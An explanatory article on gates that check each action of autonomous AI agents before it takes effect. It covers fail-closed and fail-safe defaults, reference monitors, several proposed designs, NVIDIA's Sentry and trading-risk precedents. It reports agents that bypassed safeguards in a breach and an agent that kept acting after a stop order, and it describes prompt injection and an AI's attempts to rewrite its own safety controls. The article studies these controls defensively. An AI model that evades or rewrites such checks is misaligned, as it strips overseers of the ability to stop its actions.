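# Hardware gates on autonomous AI actions, and whether halting is a safe default

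## What is a hardware gate on AI actions, and what does it mean to fail safe?

A hardware gate is a physical device that stands between an autonomous AI system and the things the system can change. The AI system proposes a step, such as a payment, a file deletion or a motor command. The step takes effect only if the device approves it, and the AI system cannot alter the device. Some of the engineers and defence writers who propose such gates also specify that the step does not happen if no approval comes. The idea draws on computer security and safety engineering, whose practitioners mean different things by "safe".

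Interest grew in 2026. Between July 11 and 13 that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR investigated the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI described the breach as a "warning shot" and said it showed that highly capable agents could bypass safeguards and carry out dangerous actions on their own.

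Current proposals differ in detail. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point favours a check outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware. A high-stakes action would wait for a limited time, then abort if it had not been approved. *DAS Execution Finality* (2026) describes a design in which an action has no effect until independent, protected stages have confirmed it. *Execution-Finality AI Interoperability* (Das, 2026) leaves control of the final effect with the platform, not the AI system using it. The last two are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the body that writes the internet's technical standards, and that body has not endorsed them.

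### A refund and a drone

An **action** is a step by an AI system that changes something outside the system. Suppose a retailer's AI agent reads a customer's complaint that a camera arrived broken, drafts an instruction to refund $500, and sends it to the payment service. Only sending the instruction is an action, because reading and drafting change nothing outside the agent.

A **gate** is a mechanism that an action must pass before it takes effect. Here it sits between the agent and the payment service and checks each instruction against a rule, which requires that the order exists, that the customer paid at least $500 for it, and that nobody has already refunded it. The gate then passes the instruction on or drops it. If it drops the instruction, nothing has changed. The retailer still has the money, the customer still has a broken camera, and a clerk can still pay the refund the next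 day.

An AI system flying a delivery drone 60 metres above a street sends new speed commands to the motors many times a second, and each command is an action by the same definition. Unlike money in an account, a drone stays where it is only while something keeps driving its motors. If a gate between the software and the motors blocks the commands, the rotors stop and the drone falls. Ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground after about three and a half seconds at a little over 120 kilometres an hour.

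A gate that refuses a bad refund is working as intended. The harder case is a gate that reaches no decision, because it has lost power, its link has broken, the human approver is asleep, or the instruction arrives in a form that no rule covers. A gate **fails closed** if it blocks actions in these cases, and **fails open** if it lets them through. With the refund, failing closed makes the customer wait, whereas failing open pays out money on instructions nobody has checked. But failing closed would crash the drone over the street.

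A **hold** delays an action for a limited time while approval is pending. The customer will not notice a ten-minute hold on the refund, but if the drone's motor commands are held for four seconds, it will hit the ground before the hold ends. A **halt** stops the whole system rather than a single action. If the retailer switches the agent off, every complaint in the queue has to wait, including the one about the broken camera.

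After any of these, a designer wants the controlled process to be in a **safe state**, a condition in which it causes no unacceptable harm. The refund agent is in a safe state once it stops. The drone is in a safe state when it is on the ground with its rotors still, but reaching that state from 60 metres up takes many more motor commands, and a closed gate would block them all.

A gate can also block an action it should allow, such as a proper refund. This is a **false stop**, which process engineers in chemical plants and refineries call a spurious trip. If a supervisor deliberately lets the refund through anyway, that is an **override**. To keep the drone from falling, a designer can add a **fallback controller**, a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the main one fails or the gate blocks it.

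### Gates and kill switches

A gate blocks each action until someone approves it, while a kill switch leaves the machine running until someone stops it. Suppose every refund over $200 needs a manager's approval, and no manager is available at three in the morning. An agent behind the gate sends no $500 refunds, but one with only a kill switch keeps sending them until someone notices the problem, decides to act and gets the order through, and any refunds sent in the meantime are lost.

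A stop order may not reach every process acting for an AI system. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but a software agent handling part of the work for the system keeps issuing changes through a separate service, past the point at which anyone can safely cancel them. The operator sees a confirmation the whole time. A gate placed where shipment changes take effect would not depend on the stop order reaching every process. But it would have to cover the separate service too, and a designer who overlooked that service when designing the kill switch may well overlook it again when placing the gate.

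The two devices combine easily, because the gate can check whether the kill switch has been thrown. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes deciding on each specific action, with its specific values, based on conditions that change from minute to minute: how much of a budget the agent has spent, whether an approval is still valid, and whether somebody has thrown a kill switch.

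Some older machines fall in between. On many lawnmowers, the blade turns only while the operator holds down a lever, so the blade stops if the operator faints. Like a gate, the lever requires continuing approval, but that approval covers the whole machine, and no mechanism checks individual movements.

### The reference monitor

The computer-security side of the idea goes back to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", a person with legitimate access who writes programs to take control of the machine. Walls, guards and locked terminals don't stop someone who already has access. An AI agent with working credentials for a payment service is in much the same position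 as that user.

The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what each user or program may do. The list can be drawn as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. In the retailer's table, the cell for the agent and the payment service might contain "refund, up to $200", so the monitor would block the $500 instruction.

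Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that puts this into practice:

- It must be tamper proof. If somebody can alter the check, its results mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs have become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper proof and small enough to test.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

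These requirements are demanding, as Anderson showed with a commercial computer of the day, the Honeywell 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a simple reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. As evidence that the system was open to tampering, Anderson pointed to the number of penetration exercises that had succeeded.

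### What hardware adds

A gate can be a few lines of software, which is enough for many purposes. But if the retailer's $200 limit is in a settings file on the same computer that runs the agent, an agent with permission to edit files there can change the limit, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or trying to clear an error message. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described the same weakness in shared computers, where a hostile user who could modify the operating system could suspend the controls it contained.

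A hardware gate is a device separate from the agent's computer. It has its own memory, so nothing the agent writes on its own computer changes the rule. It has its own power, so the agent cannot switch it off, and it keeps running if the agent's computer crashes. The owner changes the rule by a method the agent cannot use, such as turning a key in the casing. The device must also sit at a point the action has to pass through, which on the drone is the wiring between the flight computer and the motors. For the refund, the device could hold a cryptographic key and sign each approved instruction, and the payment service would be set to ignore any instruction without that signature.

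All this helps mainly with tampering. If the agent has a second route to the payment service, it can bypass even a well-built device, and a device containing a few hundred thousand instructions is no easier to test than GCOS was. Anderson himself argued for hardware largely because of efficiency. He thought a software check might be acceptable in a system that only answered queries, but a machine on which users wrote and ran their own programs would need hardware to do the checking efficiently.

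### Refuse unless permitted

A list of permissions will have gaps, so a system needs a default for requests the list doesn't cover. Most security engineers still learn the default that Saltzer and Schroeder gave in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under "fail-safe defaults", one of their eight design principles, a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credited the principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel.

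Saltzer and Schroeder called a mistaken refusal "a safe situation" because people detect it quickly. In any large system, the designers will overlook something. Suppose the retailer's engineers wrote rules for refunds but forgot that the agent can also issue gift cards. If the gate refuses whatever no rule permits, the first customer the agent offers a gift card doesn't get it and complains, and the engineers find the gap that afternoon. If the gate permits whatever no rule forbids, the agent issues gift cards without limit, and nobody notices the problem until the accounts come in.

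That argument works well for missing rules but less well for a gate with a flat battery, so people who cite fail-safe defaults in favour of failing closed are stretching it somewhat. A failure can be detected quickly and still be dangerous, as when a drone falls near bystanders. Saltzer and Schroeder also counted "unauthorized denial of use" as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information. Their examples ranged from crashing a system to firing a bullet into a computer. By that standard, an outsider who jams the retailer's gate and stops every refund has breached the retailer's security, even though no money moved.

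### Interlocks and fail-safe design

Engineers developed a similar device, the interlock, for machinery that can injure people. Like a gate, an interlock keeps a machine from operating until some condition is met. For example, a factory robot will not start while the door in its safety fence is open, and a car with an ignition interlock will not start until the driver gives a breath sample below the alcohol limit.

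A device is fail-safe if it is built so that its failure causes little or no harm to people, equipment or surroundings. On railways with semaphore signals, a cable holds the arm at "clear", and if the cable snaps, the arm drops to "danger" under its own weight. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so they come on if a pipe splits. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, and if the power fails, the rods fall into the core and shut down the chain reaction.

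In each of these examples, the process needs energy or a signal to keep going and comes to rest without it. These designs work because stopping is harmless, or at least much less harmful than continuing, and the designers established that first. Where that isn't true, engineers use other approaches. For a pilot landing on an aircraft carrier, the fail-safe procedure is to push the throttle to full power at touchdown, so that the aircraft can take off again if the arresting wires fail to catch it. Some systems have to keep running whatever happens, so engineers give them spare capacity, such as several engines with separate controls and fuel supplies.

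The two traditions also address different risks. An interlock mainly guards against accidents, and accident summaries describe operators who deliberately bypassed one to work on a machine. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a mechanism that prevents mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass has little value as protection. Anderson's model assumed that the physical components worked properly or tolerated faults, and he added that faults had rarely mattered for security in practice. The model also left out user identification, the physical protection of the equipment and the security of its communications. A hardware gate on an AI system must both hold against software that may find a way around it and behave tolerably when a wire comes loose.

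A designer can often satisfy both safety and security requirements, but not always. The standard example is an electric lock on the door of a burning building when the power fails. A security engineer wants the door to stay locked to keep unauthorized people out, and calls that fail-secure. A safety engineer wants it to unlock so that people can get out, and calls that fail-safe. Saltzer and Schroeder defined security as control over who may use or modify a computer or the information in it, and their definition does not mention injury.

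The security and safety definitions agree about the $500 refund, because blocking the payment prevents an unauthorized one and hurts nobody. But if the gate fails closed while the drone is flying at 60 metres, the definitions conflict. The gate still blocks every unapproved command to the motors, so it meets the security definition even when the drone crashes into the street. A safety engineer would call this a dangerous failure, and would want to know what the drone does when commands stop before the gate is fitted.

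## How do the proposed gates work?

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September 2026, works through a $500 refund much like the retailer's. The payment must pass two separate checks before the money is released. Sangam Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, submitted the draft himself. It is not an internet standard, and he has patent applications pending on parts of the design. The draft is worth examining closely because he spells out each step, including those where something goes wrong.

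### One refund, two checks

The agent in this design cannot pay anyone directly. When it decides to issue a refund, the system only writes a description of the payment. The description lists the agent, the model behind it, the payment tool, the amount, the customer's number, the purpose, and the source of the instruction. It also includes an expiry time, the version number of the retailer's current rules, and a single-use number that prevents anyone from resubmitting an old description.

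The system then uses a cryptographic function to derive a short string of characters, called a digest, from the description. The same description always gives the same digest, and changing a single digit in the description gives a different one.

Next, the description goes to a checker, which Das calls a Protected Enforcement Domain. It runs where the agent cannot interfere with it, for example on a secure chip. The checker rejects any description that is malformed or that it has already received. It confirms that the rules are still current and that nobody has withdrawn the permissions. Then it compares the purpose, tool and amount with what the retailer allows, and checks where the instruction came from and the state of the software that produced it.

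If everything passes, the checker records its decision and issues an authority for this one refund, but no money moves yet. The authority contains the digest and an expiry time, and specifies the only place it may be used. A thief who copies it cannot use it, because the holder must also prove possession of a secret key.

In the refund example, the authority is acted on by the dispatcher, the software that passes instructions to the payment service (Das's general term is a Finality Sink). The dispatcher repeats much of the work instead of relying on the checker's approval. It recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send, compares it with the digest in the authority, and checks that the authority is unexpired and unused and that the rules have not changed in the meantime. It then marks the authority as used and releases the payment in one indivisible step, so two copies arriving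 together cannot both succeed.

### When the amount changes or the network drops

If a faulty program between the checker and the dispatcher changes $500 to $5,000, the digest of the altered instruction no longer matches the one in the authority, so the dispatcher refuses the payment. To pay $5,000, the agent would have to start again with a new description, and the checker would compare that amount with the retailer's limit.

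The digest doesn't detect an amount that was wrong from the start. If a customer's email tricks the agent into requesting $500 for a $50 camera strap, the digests still match at every step. Only the checker's rules can catch this error, perhaps by requiring the checker to look up the strap's price or to treat instructions from customers' emails as suspect.

Suppose the checker must query a server to confirm that the agent's permission still stands, and the connection times out. Under Das's rules, a timeout, a missing record or uncertainty never counts as approval. The checker must refuse the refund or send it for a slower review, so the gate fails closed. If the connection recovers but the authority reaches the dispatcher after its expiry time, the dispatcher rejects it as stale. In Das's test settings, a description expires after 10 seconds, so even a short outage would force the refund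 process to start again.

Das's code marks the authority as used just before it makes the payment. A dispatcher crash between the two steps is harder to handle, because the authority is gone and the gate's records don't show whether the customer got the money. The customer may go unpaid if the retailer doesn't try again, or be paid twice if it does. Failing closed doesn't help, because the gate has already opened. Das acknowledges the problem and lists remedies, including idempotency keys, which are reference numbers that let a payment service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.

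### What Das tested

Das published Python code that runs the whole sequence, mostly on a $50 refund, and it passed all 58 tests he wrote for it. Some tests get an approval for one refund, then change a detail such as the destination, the tool or the arguments, and check that the dispatcher refuses the altered version. Others let the authority expire, simulate a timeout, make the list of withdrawn permissions unavailable, or present an authority meant for the payment dispatcher to a different program. One test makes 100 nearly simultaneous attempts to use the same authority and passes only if exactly one succeeds.

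He also timed the code over 5,000 runs on a server processor. The median time for the full sequence was 0.39 milliseconds, 95% of runs finished within 0.46 milliseconds, and the slowest took 3.3 milliseconds. These timings exclude the network and the payment itself.

They also cover only what Das calls the hot path, a quick route for frequent, low-risk actions that uses rules already stored locally. Riskier actions take a cold path, which can include a fresh check with a remote server or a person's approval. In his test settings, refunds of $250 or more take the cold path, and the limit is $500. The retailer's $500 refund would therefore take the cold path, for which Das gives no timings. If a manager took ten minutes to approve it, the 0.39 milliseconds would be a negligible part of the delay.

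The draft's code uses no special hardware, although its full title refers to hardware enforcement. Das states that the checker, the key holder and the dispatcher are Python objects in an ordinary software environment, and he warns against quoting his timings as if they came from a secure chip. He suggests 1 to 20 milliseconds as a rough guide for local checks on protected equipment. The code also doesn't verify that the agent's software is in its approved state, because the test sets that result as an input.

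Das wrote both the code and the tests, so 58 passes show that the design is coherent and the program does what he intended. They are weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who tries something he didn't think of. The code also can't rule out another way into the payment service, which Das says depends on how each owner sets up the system.

### Software gates with a fixed list of actions

Other researchers propose gates that are software from the outset. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes one for AI agents that help scientists. The operator draws up a fixed list of action types. For a research assistant, these might be searching, reading a document, summarizing it, saving a note, sending an email, and declassifying confidential text. The language model picks an action type and fills in the details, but it can't write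 commands itself. A checker that contains no AI then decides whether to allow the action. If it does, trusted software turns the request into a real command.

The checker is a function σ(action, details, context) that returns either "allow" or "deny". The context includes who is asking and how sensitive the data is. The function is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The retailer that forgot about gift cards would lose nothing under this design, because an action type that isn't on the list has no form to fill in.

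Bhattarai and Vu keep AI out of the checker because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which words came from whom. If a document contains hidden text telling the agent to email a secret key to an outsider, the model may well do it. A second model that checks the same text for attacks may also be fooled. But a rule that forbids emailing confidential material relies on the material's label, which persuasive wording doesn't change.

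Under the paper's theorem, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action if the checker is correctly built, contains no language model and handles every action. This follows almost directly from the conditions, and meeting them is the hard engineering problem. Bhattarai and Vu accept that good rules are difficult to write and that an agent can still do harm with actions it is allowed to take, such as sending a cruel email when it has permission to send emails.

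The proposal gives targets for such a gate but no test results. The gate should execute no forbidden actions on standard attack tests, block fewer than 5% of legitimate ones, and have a median decision time under 50 milliseconds. A retailer with 1,000 legitimate refunds a day could meet the 5% target and still have nearly 50 of them blocked. The delay matters less, because the language model usually takes seconds to respond.

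In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for the Chinese security company Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, propose a design closer to Das's. It also issues a single-use permission tied to one exact action, but it adds two levels of rules. The retailer's head office could set a root rule that no refund exceeds the price paid. A store could then add its own rule, such as requiring a photograph of the damage, but could not relax the head office's rule. All required evidence must be confirmed as valid. If the photograph is missing or out of date, or if two records conflict, the refund does not go ahead.

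Wu and colleagues' test program handles only financial transfers. It gave the expected result in 34 fixed cases and in 15 further checks on altered transfers and on the life of a permission. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly one transfer. Like Das, they warn that their results don't show that the program is ready for real use. They also point out that their gate can confirm that the required evidence is present and current, but not that it is true. For example, it would accept a convincing photograph of someone else's broken camera.

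### NVIDIA's Sentry

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells hardware for this purpose. On September 28, 2026, it announced a set of controls called the Open Agent Safety Platform. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, linked the launch to a series of incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. NVIDIA thought those incidents showed that agents could too easily get around limits built into applications.

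The platform includes software called OpenShell, which runs each agent in an isolated environment and controls the files, networks, tools and passwords it can use. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, an agent starts with no access and gets only what the owner's policies grant. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default in 1975. OpenShell is open source and can be extended to other makers' processors.

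Sentry is the part that needs particular hardware. It runs on the BlueField-4, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). The BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic and security. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent runs on one processor and the AI model on other machines, with the BlueField between them. Every request to the model for the agent's next step goes through the BlueField. NVIDIA's *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes this as the only path from the agent's machine to the model.

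Sentry uses that position in two ways. The first is a proxy, a program that receives the agent's network traffic and decides whether to pass it on. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reported that Sentry can inspect requests and responses, verify identity, and apply access rules to data, tools and online services. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with its post, the proxy also decrypts the traffic and tests requests against written policy rules. The summary also mentions AI models that classify the agent's messages and look for drift in its behaviour. Bhattarai and Vu would presumably trust the written rules more than the classifiers.

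The other is memory inspection. The BlueField reads parts of the memory of the agent's computer directly, without relying on any software on that computer. It can list newly started programs and unexpected network connections, according to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the manual for an earlier version of this tool. It also computes a digest of each running program, which won't match the approved version's digest if the program has been altered. If the retailer's refund agent started a program it wasn't supposed to run, the evidence would be in memory even if the agent's own logs looked normal.

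When an agent tries to cross its boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it. NVIDIA says this happens "within milliseconds", according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), but the meaning of that figure depends on when the measurement starts. A payment instruction can also leave a computer within milliseconds, so a quarantine triggered by a bad refund might come too late to stop that refund, though it should stop the next one. NVIDIA also says that a partner's product, ServiceNow's AI Passport, lets a business withdraw an agent's access within seconds.

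In the terms used so far, Sentry's proxy is a gate and its quarantine is an automatic kill switch, which halts the whole agent, including its work on queued complaints. Sentry differs from Das's design mainly in that it applies standing policies to an agent's traffic and behaviour, whereas Das requires a fresh, single-use authority for each refund. Sentry might therefore not stop an agent that pays the wrong customer while staying inside its permitted boundary. The two approaches are compatible, and Das lists data processing units among the devices that could host his checks.

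It is unclear what happens to the traffic if Sentry itself fails. NVIDIA says that monitoring and enforcement continue if the agent's computer is compromised, but that does not cover a fault in the BlueField card. If the card lost power, the agent would presumably lose its only path to the model and stall. If only the proxy program crashed, the traffic might stop or pass unchecked, depending on how NVIDIA built it. A hospital and a retailer could reasonably want different behavior in a failure, and both would need to know what Sentry does before buying it.

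### A gate in front of the motors

The last point at which a gate can stop a robot's action is just before the motors. Burak Oktenli of Georgetown University designed a small wheeled robot around such a gate and self-published the plans as *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*. The parts cost less than $500 and include two computers. A Raspberry Pi, which is a single-board computer, handles the sensors and plans the route, while a separate microcontroller runs the gate and drives the motors.

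Every movement command from the Raspberry Pi has to pass the gate, which checks that the command has the right format, has arrived in time, and is within the rover's current level of authority. The gate can also clamp a command, which means reducing an excessive value to the limit. If the planner sends a command for two metres a second and the limit is one, the rover moves at one. A refund gate could in theory do the same and pay $200 of a $500 claim, but a partial refund would probably not satisfy the customer.

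The level of authority depends on how far the rover's sensors agree. If the laser scanner reports a clear path and the camera shows a wall, a trust score between 0 and 1 drops quickly, and it recovers slowly once the sensors agree again. Oktenli defines four levels:

- At full autonomy, the rover plans and drives by itself.
- At constrained autonomy, it keeps to cautious routes and a speed limit, and it alerts the operator.
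- At limited autonomy, it waits or returns to base, and anything beyond holding safely needs supervision.
- In safe mode, the motors are off until an operator sends a recovery command or resets the rover by hand.

The rover drops a level when trust falls below 0.6 but climbs back only when trust exceeds 0.8. Without that gap, a score hovering around 0.6 would switch the rover back and forth between levels. Oktenli also requires the rover to spend a minimum time at each level before moving up, and allows no more than two changes in any ten seconds.

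An emergency stop button and a watchdog can also stop the rover. The watchdog is a timer that the main computer must keep resetting. If the computer freezes, the timer runs out and the motors switch off. Cutting the radio link to the operator should have the same effect. The gate therefore fails closed. This suits a slow rover on level ground, which just stops, but the same safe mode would bring the delivery drone down in the street.

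A motor gate also has much less time than a refund gate. Oktenli's simulator runs at about 100 steps a second, which leaves 10 milliseconds for each step. Das's median of 0.39 milliseconds would fit, at least on his test machine. A gate that took 50 milliseconds, the limit Bhattarai and Vu set for their median, would deliver each command five steps late. By then, the obstacle the command was meant to avoid could be closer than the planner assumed.

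Oktenli has a clear plan for a motor gate, but no results are available yet. He plans to run seven experiments, each with at least 30 trials, and count unsafe actions with and without the controls. The experiments include false laser readings and a lost radio link. His project page describes the rover as an implemented system in one place, but its status list shows assembly, software and physical testing as unfinished.

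### Trading algorithms

The closest working precedent comes from stock markets, where programs have long sent orders faster than anyone can review them. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker must check orders before they reach the market and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that look like duplicates, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer whose trading program keeps hitting a limit cannot raise it.

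A slow check can make these customers miss a trade, so some firms build the checks into field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. Each order passes through the chip on its way to the exchange, and the chip blocks any order that breaks a limit. The chip is in effect a hardware gate, although the program sending the orders may be a simple trading rule with no AI in it.

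The case of Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows what can happen when a check is missing from the last step. The SEC described the case in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new software on the system that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a disused program, and on the morning of August 1, 2012, the new system's instructions accidentally started it. The program was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. But years earlier Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, so the program kept sending orders.

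While trying to fill 212 customer orders that went through the faulty server, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set the old program running on those too.

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight had some controls. But the SEC found that Knight had no adequate check where orders left for the market, such as one comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control that could stop the orders. Das's dispatcher addresses the same weakness by comparing the final instruction with the approved one just before the money moves, so an earlier approval isn't enough.

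The precedent has limits. Trading checks use prices, quantities and running totals, which a chip can compare almost instantly. Judging whether a customer deserves a refund for a broken camera is a different kind of task, and a gate can do it only as well as its rules and records allow. Still, brokers have run these checks every trading day for about fifteen years, and none of the AI designs has a comparable record.

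| Design | Where the gate sits | What it inspects | How it fails | What its makers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das's protocol | A protected checker, then the point where the action takes effect | The exact action, its origin, current rules and permissions | Closed: doubt or a timeout means refusal or a slower review | 58 software tests passed; median 0.39 ms on the hot path; no secure hardware |
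| Bhattarai and Vu's command gate | Software between the language model and its tools | Action type, details, user and data labels | Denies anything outside the fixed list | Targets only |
| Wu and colleagues' grants | Software at the last point where an action can be denied | The exact action, two levels of rules, and evidence | Closed if evidence is missing, expired or in conflict | One type of transfer, in software |
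| NVIDIA's Sentry | A separate processor between the agent and its model | Network traffic and the memory of the agent's computer | Unclear if Sentry itself fails | On sale; "within milliseconds" is the vendor's claim |
| Oktenli's rover | A microcontroller in front of the motors | Command format, timing and limits, and agreement between sensors | Closed: motors off | Simulator built; no results yet, and physical tests unfinished |
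| Pre-trade risk checks | The broker's system, sometimes a programmable chip, before the exchange | Price, size, duplicates and total exposure | Rejects orders outside the limits | In daily use since 2011 |

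## Can a gate be made impossible to bypass, and which harms would it miss?

Some gate makers claim that agents cannot bypass their gates. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes a "mandatory, non-bypassable" layer between an agent's reasoning and the outside world. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, make a similar claim for a software gate from their company, ARYA Labs. Anderson's three requirements are a fair test of such claims because security engineers still use them. The US government's catalogue of security controls repeats them almost unchanged, according to the copy in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but even its baseline for high-impact systems leaves them out. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, called the reference monitor an ideal and said that real systems are imperfect.

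### Finding every route

To meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check, the retailer has to find every way its agent could give money away. Besides sending a refund instruction, the agent may be able to issue store credit, mark an unpaid invoice as settled, or open the payment service's website and fill in the form a clerk would use.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, described the same difficulty with a much simpler rule, that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Das requires users of his protocol to consider other routes to the same result, such as a direct call to a service, a web browser or a different plug-in. He also requires that the final check be able to keep the payment from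 completing, so a firewall or safety classifier doesn't qualify merely because it inspects instructions.

The list of routes also goes out of date. Suppose the retailer approves an outside tool because it only looks up orders, and the tool's maker later adds a command that cancels them. Das calls this "verb creep". A gate that allows the whole tool would let cancellations through, whereas a gate with a fixed list of allowed commands would block the new one until somebody adds it to the list.

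If the payment service acts only on instructions signed with a key inside the hardware device, the retailer no longer has to find every program that can reach the service, because none of them can produce the signature. Store credit is probably in a different system, though, which would need its own signature check. Motors are easier to gate because an engineer can trace the wires, but a delivery drone may also have a latch that releases the parcel, which a gate on the motor wires doesn't cover.

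*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate on a separate machine from the agent. The paper acknowledges that if an attacker fully compromises the agent's software and the agent still has built-in tools, it can act without going through the gate. It offers three remedies, but each depends on how the customer sets up the system. Dobrin and Chmiel require their gate to be on the only path to an action. Their build process rejects a system with a missing checkpoint, and a background program looks for actions that took effect without passing the expected checkpoints. That program can reveal a forgotten route only after something has used it.

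### Tampering, updates and keys

A separate device prevents the agent from changing the rule, but authorized people can still change it. Irvine pointed out that the reference monitor concept does not address whether a policy is appropriate. If a manager mistakenly sets the limit at $2,000 instead of $200, the device will enforce the $2,000 limit.

Rules also have to change, so the device needs a way to accept new ones. Dobrin and Chmiel fix their gate's enforcement functions when they compile it, so adding one means building and installing a new version. They put the rules that change more often in a separate program and restrict who can edit them. In that program, an empty list of patterns for a path allows everything on that path, which is the opposite of the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A careless deletion could therefore open the gate, although Dobrin and Chmiel treat emptying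 a list as a privileged operation.

If the gate accepts only signed rules, its security depends on who holds the signing key. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that their design does not stop an operator who signs a malicious rule. Outsiders could detect the misuse afterwards from a signed log, and the company plans to require several people's approval but hasn't built that yet. Their tests also assumed that the attacker could not read the operator's key. A physical device has an advantage here because it can use a key without releasing it, and Das recommends keys held this way.

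Das also warns that a device that returns to an earlier saved state may lose its record of having used an authority, or of the retailer having withdrawn a permission. He recommends protected counters that can only go up, which secure chips commonly provide.

Researchers with physical access have broken secure chips. The risk depends on where the device is, since a card in a locked data centre is much harder to reach than a chip on a drone that lands on strangers' property.

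### Small enough to verify

Dobrin and Chmiel went further than most towards verifying their gate. They wrote a separate function to decide whether to send a request to the gate after it has stopped responding. The function has three inputs: the state of the connection, whether a waiting period has passed, and whether a trial request is already under way. The connection has three possible states and the other inputs are yes-or-no, so there are only 12 cases. An automated checker confirmed that the function permits a request only in the cases where it should. The checker worked on the code that the company ships, so the result doesn't depend on whether a separate mathematical model matches that code.

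That is strong evidence about one small function, but it does not cover whether the retailer's refund rule is right or whether every refund reaches the gate. For most of the rest, Dobrin and Chmiel rely on tests. They had an AI system try to rewrite its own safety controls in a copy of their production setup. The gate refused all 704 attempts to change the safety-critical parts and allowed 296 harmless changes. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 more changes, including 91 harmless ones. They chose the attacks themselves, and they describe the results as evidence about those attacks, not a proof of completeness.

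Updates can undo this kind of work. When the company rewrote its gate in a different programming language, the old and new versions gave matching results in 1,000 test cases. A fuller check of the live system then found nine differences that routine sampling had missed. Irvine described a worse pattern from the years before Anderson's report, when vendors usually introduced new flaws while repairing those that penetration teams had found.

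A gate is easier to verify when its rule is simpler. A motor gate that compares a speed with a limit needs very little code, and an engineer can test it thoroughly. A refund gate has to confirm that the order exists, so it must read the order database, and the retailer then has to trust that database and everyone who can edit it.

### What stopping can enforce

Even a gate that meets all three requirements cannot enforce some rules. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. These include reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware enforcement. He proved that they can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing, not necessarily an injury, never happens.

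A rule is a safety property if every violation of it becomes irreparable at some definite step. "Never refund more than the customer paid" qualifies, because a monitor can stop the agent just before the excessive refund. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" doesn't, because however long the customer has waited, the refund might still come later. Schneider's example was a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

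Adding a deadline to a requirement doesn't let a gate enforce it. "Refund every valid claim within 14 days" is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent the violation by stopping the agent, because time still passes. Schneider made this point about access to a shared resource, and noted that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Similarly, a gate on the drone can block commands to climb above 120 metres, but it can't ensure that the drone lands before its battery runs out, because the battery keeps draining while the gate blocks commands.

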